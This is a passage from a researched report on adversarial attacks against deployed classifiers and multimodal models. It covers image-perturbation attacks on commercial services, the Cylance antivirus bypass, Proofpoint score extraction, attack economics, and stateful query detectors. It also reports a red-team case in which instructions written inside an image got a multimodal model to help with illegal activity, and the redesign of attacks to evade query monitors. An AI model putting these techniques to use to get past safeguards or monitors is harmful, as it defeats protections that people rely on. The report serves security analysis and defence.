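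*Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports attacks that used simpler substitute models to fool classifiers trained on Amazon's and Google's prediction services, with success rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. The attack on Google took 800 queries.

Papernot and colleagues also found that their approach got past some defences on the target, because the attacker computes the change on the substitute, which those defences don't protect.

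The demonstration had considerable limits. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the range from black to white, even more than Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for handwritten digits. The attacker couldn't choose which wrong answer the classifier gave, and when the changes were large, MetaMind classified most digits as 4s or 8s. The researchers had created the target models on their own accounts, so, as they put it, "no damage was caused".

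Google's Cloud Vision service is closer to what an outsider would face, because Google trained it on its own data. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues made the first targeted attack on it. The service returned a varying number of labels for each image, its scores weren't probabilities, and Google had not published a full list of the possible labels. The researchers started with a photograph of a dog and altered it until it looked like a particular photograph of skiers, while keeping "dog" among the labels. Cloud Vision's top label for the final image was "Dog", with a score of 91%. No pixel value differed from the skiing photograph by more than a tenth of the brightness range.

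The 2018 paper demonstrated its attack on Google with only one image. Its success rates, from 90% to 99.2%, are for attacks on an Inception v3 network with restricted access. When the attacker could see only the top label and its score, the median attack on this network took 49,624 queries. With the label alone, it took 2.7 million. At the $2.40 per thousand queries that Clarifai, another image service, then charged, these attacks would have cost about $120 and $6,500 per image.

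Attackers soon needed far fewer queries, though on an easier task. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) reports a 91% success rate on 100 images against Cloud Vision, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The attack used 20 substitute models and changed pixel values by at most 12 brightness levels. The task was easier because any new top label counted as a success, so a change from "skiing" to "ski" would have qualified.

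### Image recognition services in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still fool commercial labelling services, although they often test few images. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) ran transfer attacks on services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The services' average accuracy was 60% on unaltered images and 22.9% under an attack published in 2023, and the paper's own method lowered it further. The attacks did not cause all of these errors, because Tencent and Baidu got fewer than half of the unaltered images right. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports that an attack on Baidu combining transfer and queries misled the top three categories for 92% of 50 images. For many of those images, the attack succeeded before it had used all its queries.

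The recent evidence on Google's and Amazon's classifiers consists largely of examples. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) shows a few images that Google's Cloud Vision gave the label the attacker had chosen, including one labelled "American lobster" with a confidence of 0.89. *GreedyPixel* lowered the correct label's score on both Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition, sometimes to zero.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tested a label-only attack on services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. It reports a success rate more than 44% better than a rival attack's on Tencent, with fewer queries, and concludes that online services are severely vulnerable to low-budget adversaries. It also says that it compared its attack with only one rival because commercial queries cost so much. Both can be true, because a researcher has to pay to test many images and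 an attacker may need only one.

### Multimodal models

A multimodal language model takes a picture and a written question and answers in text. It has no fixed list of classes, so researchers test whether an altered picture makes the model describe a different subject that they chose in advance.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, paired 1,000 photographs with 1,000 target photographs. They altered each original so that five publicly available image models would represent it much like its target, changing no pixel value by more than 16 brightness levels. Altering each image took just under two minutes and required no queries to the commercial models.

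They then sent the altered photographs to six commercial models and asked each for a one-sentence description. A language model scored from 0 to 1 how closely each description matched the one that the same commercial model gave for the target photograph. A score above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates of their method, PRAF-Attack, and of M-Attack, an earlier method they ran on the same pairs.

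| Commercial model | M-Attack (2025) | PRAF-Attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.1% | 92.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 23.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.2% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 27.9% | 70.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 44.2% | 69.2% |
| Claude 4.7 | 52.7% | 76.5% |

The newer OpenAI and Google models resisted both attacks better than the older ones, but the newer Claude model did worse than its predecessor. Wang and colleagues conclude that "model updates do not necessarily guarantee improved adversarial robustness". M-Attack was less successful on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-4o, but the better attack made up most of the difference.

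*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports even higher rates. With 121 queries per image, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-5, 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no queries to the target, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. Letting Claude reason at length before answering lowered the no-query rate only from 64% to 60%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used only 100 pairs and counted any similarity score of at least 0.3 as a success, so their result is not evidence of progress since Wang and colleagues' paper. When they checked the descriptions for three keywords chosen for each target, 73% to 91% matched at least one keyword, but only 10% to 22% matched all three. The descriptions therefore often captured the gist of the attacker's picture but missed the details. The attack was also weaker with a smaller perturbation budget.

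The two papers also report different success rates for an older method, FOA-Attack. Wang and colleagues measured 50.7% on "Claude 4.6", while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 20% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the laxer threshold. The exact percentages therefore deserve little weight. None of the models tested was its maker's newest by December 2026.

The general finding seems solid, though. An attacker who has never queried a leading commercial model can often make it describe a picture the attacker chose instead of the one it is given. This used to be much harder. Ilyas and colleagues mention a 2017 transfer attack on Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples worked.

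Shared components may be part of the reason. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) tested an attack on several image encoders, the parts of multimodal models that turn pictures into numbers. The attack worked 82% of the time on a version of CLIP, a widely used public encoder, and 39% to 52% of the time on three others. The paper calls this result preliminary. If it holds up, a company that builds on a popular public encoder makes it easier for an attacker to choose a substitute model, even if the company's customers don't know which encoder it uses.

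### The Cylance antivirus bypass

Misclassification matters more in a security product. In July 2019 the Australian security company Skylight Cyber announced that it could get almost any malicious program past CylancePROTECT, BlackBerry's antivirus software. Its neural network scored files from −1,000 for the most malicious to 1,000 for the most benign. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) reports that adding text strings from a harmless program raised one hacking tool's score from −852 to 999. Of 384 malicious files, 88.54% passed as benign.

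Skylight had far more access than a user of an online service has. It had a copy of the product, took it apart, and could score any file in private. This is close to a white-box attack, although any buyer of the software could have done the same.

The changes were also large. Skylight first added about 5 megabytes of strings and later cut this to 60 kilobytes. This was therefore an evasion attack, but not a perturbation attack in the sense of a small change. It is still evidence that deployed classifiers are exposed, because the altered programs ran as before and people rarely look inside a program file.

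SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight published its findings before the vendor had a chance to prepare a fix. Three days later, BlackBerry said the issue was "not a universal bypass as reported" and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. According to CERT/CC, the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. But Skylight had run altered malware on machines protected by Cylance and reported that no other part of the product stopped the files.

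BlackBerry made three changes to the product:

- It added checks for tampering to the software that reads each file.
- It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carry disproportionate weight.
- It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

In September, BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) announced that the testing company SE Labs had altered widespread malware using Skylight's technique and others, and that the updated product caught every variation. SE Labs ran this test at BlackBerry's request. A day later, Skylight wrote that the home edition was still vulnerable and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

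CERT/CC expected the patch to block the strings Skylight had used, but not to fix the problem. It judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It inferred this from neural networks in other fields, such as face recognition, and acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files makes such attacks harder. Some evidence did exist for PDFs. Ilyas and colleagues describe a 2016 attack that evolved malicious PDFs until a classifier accepted them, without removing their malicious behaviour. The SE Labs result points the other way, but it covers only one product and techniques the testers chose.

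### The Proofpoint email filter

Proofpoint's email filter wrote its spam scores into email headers, the technical lines that most readers never see, which gave outsiders the data they needed to train a substitute model. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, released code that built a copy of the scoring model from a collection of these scores. An attacker could then study the copy to learn how to write emails that score well.

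It is less clear whether such emails reached anyone's inbox. AVID's *ProofPoint Evasion* (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, describes malicious emails that received favourable scores and went undetected by the live system. Neither the entry nor Pearce and Landers' description of the code gives a success rate.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint disputes the importance of the copied score. The company said that the score was an interim value that the product doesn't use directly to block spam, and that the engine behind it isn't used to detect malware. It added that the vast majority of its customers also use a newer engine, which updates its scoring in real time for each recipient and so can't be copied this way. If this is right, a good score on the copied model would often not be enough to get an email delivered.

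Still, Proofpoint listed every version of its Email Protection product as affected. It announced no patch for the model, but advised customers to block mail to nonexistent recipients so that outsiders couldn't collect scores from bounced messages. It also offered the option of removing the scores from headers. It rated the severity 3.7 out of 10, or "low". The Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE gives the same score in its record of the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634* (2020).

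### From a wrong answer to harm

Most demonstrations on image services only get the service to give a wrong answer, which is not in itself an outcome that anyone would want. For example, nobody profits when Google labels a group of skiers "dog". Even a demonstration that produced an outcome someone wanted would not show that an attacker has harmed anybody.

Researchers who study adversarial examples have made this criticism themselves. In a 2021 talk, *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini asked "Do we have real attacks yet?" and checked whether published attacks had new ideas, targeted a real system and used a realistic threat model. Many failed at least one of these tests. Carlini suggested content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as better targets, since people have obvious reasons to evade them.

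The Cylance bypass meets this standard, because a criminal would want an antivirus product to let malware through. A few recent experiments also test outcomes that somebody might want. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, altered images make a shopping agent (a program that buys things on a user's behalf) ignore the user's price limit, which would suit a dishonest seller. The attack worked on GPT-4o 13% to 16% of the time when the researchers computed it on one substitute model, and 41% to 45% of the time when they used several. The higher range is about half the rate at which Wang and colleagues got GPT-4o to misdescribe a picture, though the methods and measures of success differ.

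Someone posting a banned picture would want a moderation service to miss it. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) examines how simple image transformations affect the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google. It calls the robustness of such services to simple visual changes "comparatively underexplored", because earlier audits had mostly covered text. This gap is odd, since researchers have tested Google's general labelling service with perturbed photographs since at least 2018.

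Some privacy tools alter photographs slightly to stop face recognition from matching them. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) found that such changes gave at best 74% protection on Amazon Rekognition. This is weak for privacy, since one matched photograph may be enough to identify someone, but a fraudster with the same success rate could try again after a failure.

None of these demonstrations had a victim. Papernot and colleagues attacked their own models, Skylight ran malware on its own virtual machines, and CERT/CC's warning does not mention any criminal use of the Cylance bypass.

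People who hold this view reply that security work shouldn't wait for victims, which is how the field treats other software flaws. Evidence that an attack could work was enough to prompt public notices about the Cylance and Proofpoint flaws. CERT/CC published its warning about Cylance two weeks after Skylight's announcement, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) passed it on in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). The Proofpoint flaw received an entry in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

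This practice is reasonable because a lack of reported victims is weak evidence that no one has been attacked. When an antivirus product marks a file as benign, it raises no alarm for anyone to investigate. Another reason is that methods become easier to use once someone has published them. CERT/CC judged that unsophisticated attackers could exploit the Cylance flaw with little effort, whether the success rate was 85% or 50%.

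The reply is strongest for flaws like these two, where a vendor can remove manipulable features or stop exposing scores without rebuilding everything. It is a weaker reason to spend heavily on every classifier, because a company has many possible flaws to fix and has to rank them. Proofpoint's flaw, for example, was real and public but was officially rated "low" severity.

CERT/CC advised developers to test their models with publicly available attack tools and to keep using signatures, rules and other traditional detection methods alongside the models. It didn't ask companies to make their models immune. Skylight similarly recommended using machine learning mainly for unknown threats and checking its results with older techniques.

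## The case that attackers have easier ways

Sceptics accept that small changes can fool classifiers, but doubt that many attackers will bother to compute them, because most have easier ways to get what they want. In the sceptics' best-known example, researchers have altered stop signs so that a classifier misreads them, but someone who wants self-driving cars to drive through a junction without stopping can knock the sign over.

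### Few attackers have to hide the change

The stop sign example comes from *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Goodfellow, a co-author, had helped introduce the fast gradient sign method four years earlier. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of a self-driving car have to plan for missing signs even if no one attacks the classifier.

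The broader target of the paper is the perturbation budget. Well over fifty papers on defences had assumed that the attacker starts with a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would need a change that nobody could detect, and they didn't find a compelling one. What real attackers have to preserve is usually something else:

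- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable. The viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with heavy cropping.
- A spammer has to get the advertisement across, and a malware author needs a program that runs. Both can write something new instead of making small changes to an existing example.
- A banned person who wants to get past face recognition cameras and security guards has to look like an ordinary visitor. Any convincing disguise will do.
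- A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can show it anything at all.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined the scenarios that defence papers had used as motivation. In one, a driver alters a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. But a person may review the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to people as well would work better. In another, an altered cheque makes a cash machine read too large an amount. A bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse the payment, which makes ordinary forgery more attractive.

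The easiest attack in the paper is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs without changing them and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Against a classifier with a 5% error rate, this takes 20 attempts on average. A defence that makes the model resist small changes but doubles its error rate on ordinary inputs would cut that to 10.

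They also attacked the resistant digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, this time ignoring the budget. Drawing a line at a random angle across the digit produced an error after a median of six queries, and people could still read the digit.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about the test set attack, and the paper includes his dissent. In his view, the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. The fast gradient sign method does well on all three, while the test set attack depends on luck. This seems right for an attacker who needs one particular picture to be misclassified and can't substitute another.

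Gilmer and colleagues concede that a less visible change can be useful, because it is easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone notices. Someone will soon put a fallen stop sign back up, but a subtly altered one might stay in place for months. So stealth has some value to an attacker, but it is rarely strictly necessary, although the formula in most papers requires it.

### What an attack costs

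If attackers are free to choose their method, the resources an attack takes matter more than the size of the perturbation. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) develops this argument. The group includes researchers from Meta, Norton and universities, and the paper grew out of a seminar where people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess".

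Apruzzese and colleagues assume that any attacker with enough resources will succeed, so a defence can only increase the resources an attack needs. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who said that building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognizable pattern takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. Berlin also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common.

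They propose that anyone who assesses a threat should do so in three steps:

1. Compare the attacker's likely benefit with the attacker's cost. This gives the likelihood of the attack.
2. Combine the likelihood with the damage that a successful attack would do. This gives the risk.
3. Compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure.

The first two steps can give conflicting results, since a loss for the victim isn't always a gain for the attacker. For example, making a hospital's classifier miss a tumour could be fatal for the patient but would earn most criminals nothing. The resources counted should also include people's time, which query counts don't measure. In one evasion contest, the team that used the fewest queries was the last to finish.

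Researchers rarely measure any of this. Apruzzese and colleagues went through all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences in 2019–2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning. Of these, 78 considered only deep learning, although many companies use simpler models. Only 3 gave a cost in money, and those counted expenses but not human effort. More than a quarter of the 88 didn't mention economics, and only 20% included experiments on real systems. While 63% were about images, 5% covered malware, phishing or network intrusion, where attackers certainly exist.

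This count reflects researchers' habits, not attackers' behaviour. It shows that researchers have published little on what a perturbation attack costs compared with the alternatives, so such attacks could be cheaper than sceptics assume.

The paper's title is also stronger than its conclusion. Apruzzese and colleagues concede at the end that "perhaps real attackers do compute gradients" and that nobody can prove it yet, because investigators can rarely tell from an input how the attacker made it.

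An attacker can run a perturbation attack without gradients, as SimBA and the Square Attack show. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes the same point in reply to the slogan.

The argument was still current in 2026. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, points out that real attackers can't see a detector's gradients and that companies don't design these detectors for outsiders to query. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack. But such changes can also be small and deliberate, so this is partly an argument for using cruder perturbations rather than abandoning them.

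### RAND's military tests

Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested the sceptical view with experiments. They imagined a near-future conflict in which an enemy wants to hide a valuable vehicle from the US Department of Defense, which uses AI to search for it in camera images, radar images and intercepted communications. They assumed the enemy could alter only physical objects and transmitted signals, since an enemy already inside the department's network could do more destructive things than change pixels.

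Zhang and colleagues first measured how much an attacker has to know, using the fast gradient sign method on a small image classifier with 73% accuracy. When the attacker knew everything about the model, accuracy fell to 8%. When the attacker knew neither the training data nor the design, and had to build a substitute model, accuracy fell to 18%. This fits poorly with RAND's headline finding that such attacks require too much knowledge. Zhang and colleagues caution that the data set was simple and uniform, which may have made the substitute unusually similar to the target.

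The evidence on delivery is stronger. Researchers designed patterns with full knowledge of the detection models, attached printed versions to a Jeep, and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. Patterns inserted digitally into images cut detection to nearly zero, but the printed ones stopped working above about 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve their details. The researchers estimate that at realistic surveillance distances, an attacker would need patterns at least the size of football fields.

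They add that even an attack that succeeds on 99% of video frames would reveal a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the attack fails independently on each frame. Neighbouring frames show almost the same view, so the failures would probably cluster, with longer gaps between clusters.

For radar, they simulated foot-wide metal reflectors on vehicles. The model's combined score for locating and identifying the vehicles dropped from 57 to 32, then recovered to 56 after they retrained it on images with reflectors. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could draw attention to whatever the enemy wants to hide.

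The last test compared a computed perturbation with crude ways of disguising a voice. The table shows how often a model identified the speaker in recordings of Mandarin Chinese.

| Change to the recording | Speaker correctly identified |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Computed perturbation | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The crude methods mostly worked better than the perturbation, and listeners didn't notice a 10% cut in the sampling rate. But the comparison is unfair because Carlini and Wagner designed the perturbation to fool speech-to-text systems, not to hide who is speaking. Zhang and colleagues also describe a newer attack, FAKEBOB, that needs only queries and succeeded 70% to 100% of the time when played through the air in laboratory tests. They thought attacks on speech systems could be getting close to practical use.

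RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the department than academic research implies. It recommends that the department keep its training data and model parameters secret, combine several kinds of sensor, and retrain quickly when it spots an attack. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) similarly calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks on US Air Force systems. RAND's conclusion does not cover decoys, which an enemy could use to swamp human analysts with false alarms.

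### Which attacks a company should expect

Most companies can't keep their systems as secret as an army can. Raff and colleagues rated the main attacks on machine learning for an average company, according to how much the attacker knows. In their ratings, "solvable" means other tools can deal with the attack without a robust model, and "impractical" means the attacker would have to spend too much to get the necessary information.

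| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |
| Extracting the model or its training data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |

The ratings are Raff and colleagues' own judgments. They call only one kind of attack realistic, evasion by an outsider, but that is the kind that people worried about deployed classifiers emphasize. They add that imperfect knowledge makes evasion much less reliable, citing a study in which gray-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

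A medical example illustrates the argument that white-box evasion is impractical. Suppose an intruder wants a hospital to treat a patient's cancer as benign. With a perturbation attack, the intruder has to break into the image store, get a copy of the model, compute the change, and replace the scan before the model reads it, without anyone noticing. Someone with that much access can probably just edit the diagnosis in the patient's record. This takes no mathematics, and it also misleads a doctor who reads the record but not the model's output.

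The example doesn't apply to someone who can only submit scans, such as the clinic owner. The "impractical" rating also depends on the company keeping the model to itself, which an antivirus vendor can't do. Raff and colleagues themselves list the Cylance bypass as white-box evasion and accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable remedies for it.

They then examined eight supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from a public catalogue called MITRE ATLAS, and looked for six shortcomings:

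1. The attacker would have to pass up an easier way of reaching the same goal.
2. Success would not give a real attacker what they want.
3. The defender could largely prevent the attack with existing methods from outside machine learning.
4. Researchers showed the attack only in an academic setting, with curated data and no complete system around the model.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
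6. A third party reported the weakness and the victim acted on it, but nobody has confirmed that a criminal used it.

The first objection applies to only one of the eight cases, a printed patch that people could wear on a hat to avoid face recognition. The second is the most common and applies to four. It applies to the Proofpoint email filter because the rest of Proofpoint's detection system was still working. Only the sixth applies to the Cylance bypass, and even under that objection, an attacker would have both the ability and a reason to act. In the case with the clearest financial harm, thieves in China used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a face check and obtained $77 million through fraudulent invoices. They evaded the face check, but not by making a small change to an input.

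So these cases support the claim that published attacks often lead nowhere useful better than they support the claim that attackers have easier ways.

### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find flaws, had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. One of the eight lessons in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system". The paper reports that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

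In one test, a model that accepts images and text usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities. When the testers wrote the instructions on top of an image instead, it often complied. Other tests combined several weaknesses in the software around the model, for example to extract a user's private data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that gradient-based attacks take a lot of computation and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't provide.

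This is good evidence about generative products, but it applies only partly to classifiers. A malware classifier doesn't follow instructions, so an attacker can't change its output with a prompt. The point about access is also weaker now, because Wang and colleagues have misled leading commercial models with photographs prepared using only public models.

### What happens when the easier ways close

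Whether a perturbation attack is worthwhile depends on the attacker's other options, which can change. The clinic owner's easiest trick was to submit another patient's abnormal scan, but that would stop working if the insurer started comparing each new scan with those it already holds. Adding faint noise to the patient's own scan may then be the easiest option left, even though it is no easier than before.

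Raff and colleagues write that if a company improves only its standard security and its models' ordinary accuracy, the adversarial attack "will eventually become the lowest-effort attack vector". They therefore want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans. They think that governments, financial institutions and companies that supply models for customers to build into other products should already treat it as a priority. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that the low risk they found "could change in the future".

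None of them estimates how soon. The timing will differ between targets, because defenders can't block some of the easier attacks. No improvement to a car's software will stop people from knocking over stop signs. But an antivirus company can keep blocking the methods that malware authors use, and each one it blocks makes the remaining weaknesses of its classifier more attractive to them.

### Where the two views part

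The disagreement comes down to five questions:

1. How much can an attacker learn about the model? Researchers may assume too much here. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which surveyed 271 practitioners, found that studies often give the attacker information that is rarely available in practice.
2. Does the change survive on its way to the model? A camera 400 feet up loses details that an uploaded file may keep.
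3. Does fooling the model defeat the system around it? A second detector or a human reviewer may still catch the attack.
4. What do attackers actually do? The sceptics point to a lack of confirmed cases, and their opponents reply that a successful evasion may leave no trace.
5. When is a defence worth its cost? Making a model robust can lower its ordinary accuracy, so the answer depends on how often attacks come and how much harm they do.

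## How much attackers can learn: access, queries and substitute models

About a third of the AI systems in a 2023 survey let outsiders submit inputs and see the outputs, which is what a query attack needs. A quarter gave outsiders no access. Grosse and colleagues ran the survey for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which compares the access researchers assume with the access companies give. They questioned 271 people who work directly with AI models or data, and 201 of them answered every question.

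Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders white-box access, letting them both inspect the model and send it inputs. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but never showed them the outputs, so an attacker would have to prepare the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it worked on the real one.

### What services allow and what they answer

Survey respondents also reported how many queries an outsider could send. The table compares their answers with the number of queries that 11 published black-box attacks need.

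| Queries allowed or needed | Systems that allow this many | Attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No reply | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that access is close to all or nothing, while researchers concentrate on the middle of the range, where few real systems fall. That research is still useful for systems with no query limit, because an attack that needs 500 queries works on them too. An attack that needs 10,000 queries would be possible on between 16.7% and 24.1% of the surveyed systems, depending on the exact limits of those in the 1,000-to-100,000 group. Reducing the requirement to 100 queries would raise the share only to 28.9%, so whether a system answers outsiders at all matters more than how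 few queries the attack needs.

These percentages are rough, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Most respondents worked for European or North American companies, and they could report only the kinds of access they knew about. The survey also weights all models equally, whether they are fraud detectors or models that nobody would bother to attack. Respondents' knowledge of security was not measurably related to the access they gave, which suggests that companies mostly decide on access for other reasons.

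Grosse and colleagues didn't ask whether the outputs included scores, because their trial runs showed that the question was too specific for such a varied group. Panebianco and colleagues report that image recognition services often return scores for the top few classes, which is enough for SimBA or the Square Attack. Security systems probably return less information. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security-critical system would return scores. For example, someone who uploads a banned picture to a social network learns only whether the picture stays up.

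Attackers see the output of some systems late or never. An insurer may take weeks to decide on a claim, and a network intrusion detector sends its alerts to the company's own staff. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) describe an attack that instead infers the detector's behaviour from signs such as response times. They consider it realistic but unreliable, because these signs also vary with network load and hardware.

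### What 10,000 queries cost

Debenedetti and colleagues measured a median of 9,731 queries for OPT, an early label-only attack, on an ImageNet classifier. If a service charged $2.40 per thousand queries, as Clarifai did in 2018, an attack that needed 10,000 queries to alter one image would cost $24. It would take a little over four days if the service also accepted only 2,400 queries a day, which was Twitter's limit on posts in 2023. Opening more accounts would shorten the wait without changing the total cost.

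Better methods make this cheaper. HopSkipJump needed a median of 1,752 queries to get equally close to the original image. That many queries would cost about $4.20 and take less than a day.

Whether $24 is too much to spend on one altered image depends on what the attacker earns from it. A fraudster who expects hundreds of dollars from a single false claim can easily afford it, but a spammer who earns a fraction of a cent per message would lose money unless the same change worked on many messages.

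The clinic owner from earlier in this report can't buy queries from the insurer and has to submit a claim for each one. At ten scans a day, 10,000 queries would take 1,000 days. The insurer would reject thousands of those claims, and somebody would likely investigate long before the clinic finished.

### Why flagged queries cost more

A query that a security system recognizes as bad can cost the attacker an account, while a harmless one costs almost nothing. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore write the cost of an attack as

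cost = Q·c + F·p,

where Q is the total number of queries, c is the basic cost of each, F is the number of flagged queries, and p is the extra penalty for each of those. Researchers had usually tried to minimize Q. On social networks, p may be 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as c, by the paper's estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter.

In tests of five label-only attacks, at least half of the queries got the answer that the attacker was trying to avoid. For one of these attacks, OPT, 4,975 of 9,731 queries did. Under Facebook's rules at the time, seven violations led to a one-day ban on posting. If each account can make seven flagged queries, OPT would use up 711 accounts to alter one image. Even at an assumed price of $1 per account, the accounts would cost about 30 times as much as the queries, which cost $24.

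So many queries get flagged because the attacker is searching for the decision boundary and keeps landing on both sides of it. Suppose that the attacker wants to locate the boundary between a harmless picture and a banned one to within a thousandth of the distance between them. There are several ways to search:

- Halving the interval each time takes about 10 queries, and the filter flags about 5 of them.
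- Moving from the harmless picture towards the banned one in tiny steps takes up to 1,000 queries, but the filter flags only the last.
- Taking large steps first and then small ones takes at most about 63 queries, of which the filter flags 2.

(The paper's title refers to a puzzle with the same solution, in which someone has to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking, and has only a few eggs.)

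How well this trade works depends on the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues adapted RayS, which limits the greatest change to any pixel value. To get within 8 brightness levels of the original, their version needed 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as before, but 2.1 to 3.4 times as many queries in total. The trade was much worse for HopSkipJump with a Euclidean limit. Flagged queries fell from 953 to about 610, but harmless ones rose from about 800 to more than a million, which would take well over a year at 2,400 posts a day. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may not be worthwhile against real security systems.

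They also tried both versions of RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original needed 225 queries per picture, 172 of which were flagged, while the adapted version needed 311, with 79 flagged. If each account allows seven violations, the original needs 25 accounts per picture and the adapted version needs 12. The changes, of up to 32 brightness levels, were visible but did not alter what the pictures showed.

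The account numbers are hypothetical, because this detector's owner sells answers to anyone and expects to receive such pictures. They are also only approximate for a real social network. A patient attacker could wait out a one-day ban and keep the account, but at ten violations Facebook's ban grew to 30 days.

None of this applies to an attacker who has a copy of the product, as Skylight had of Cylance's software, because nobody is counting failed attempts.

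### Detectors that remember past queries

A service can also try to detect query attacks, since most of them send long runs of nearly identical images. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that the service store a compact description of every query and compare each new query with the stored ones. If a new query is too similar to earlier ones, the service rejects it or bans the account. The detector kept a separate record for each account, so an attacker could avoid it by spreading queries across several accounts.

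Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, replaced these with one record for all accounts. As Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, describe it, the system handles each image as follows:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. It divides the pixels into segments and computes a hash of each, a short code that comes out the same whenever two segments are identical.
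3. It keeps 50 of these codes and compares them with the codes from earlier queries.
4. It rejects the image if too many codes match.

Blacklight clears its record of queries about once a day to keep it from growing indefinitely. Its developers say an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete even the fastest attack. None of the standard attacks they tried succeeded.

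This kind of detection may also make it harder to build a substitute model. The attack on MetaMind created new training images by slightly altering earlier ones, and *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) points out that such queries are also highly similar to one another.

Feng and colleagues later redesigned six common attacks to evade Blacklight and three similar detectors, and the success rate of the best ones rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

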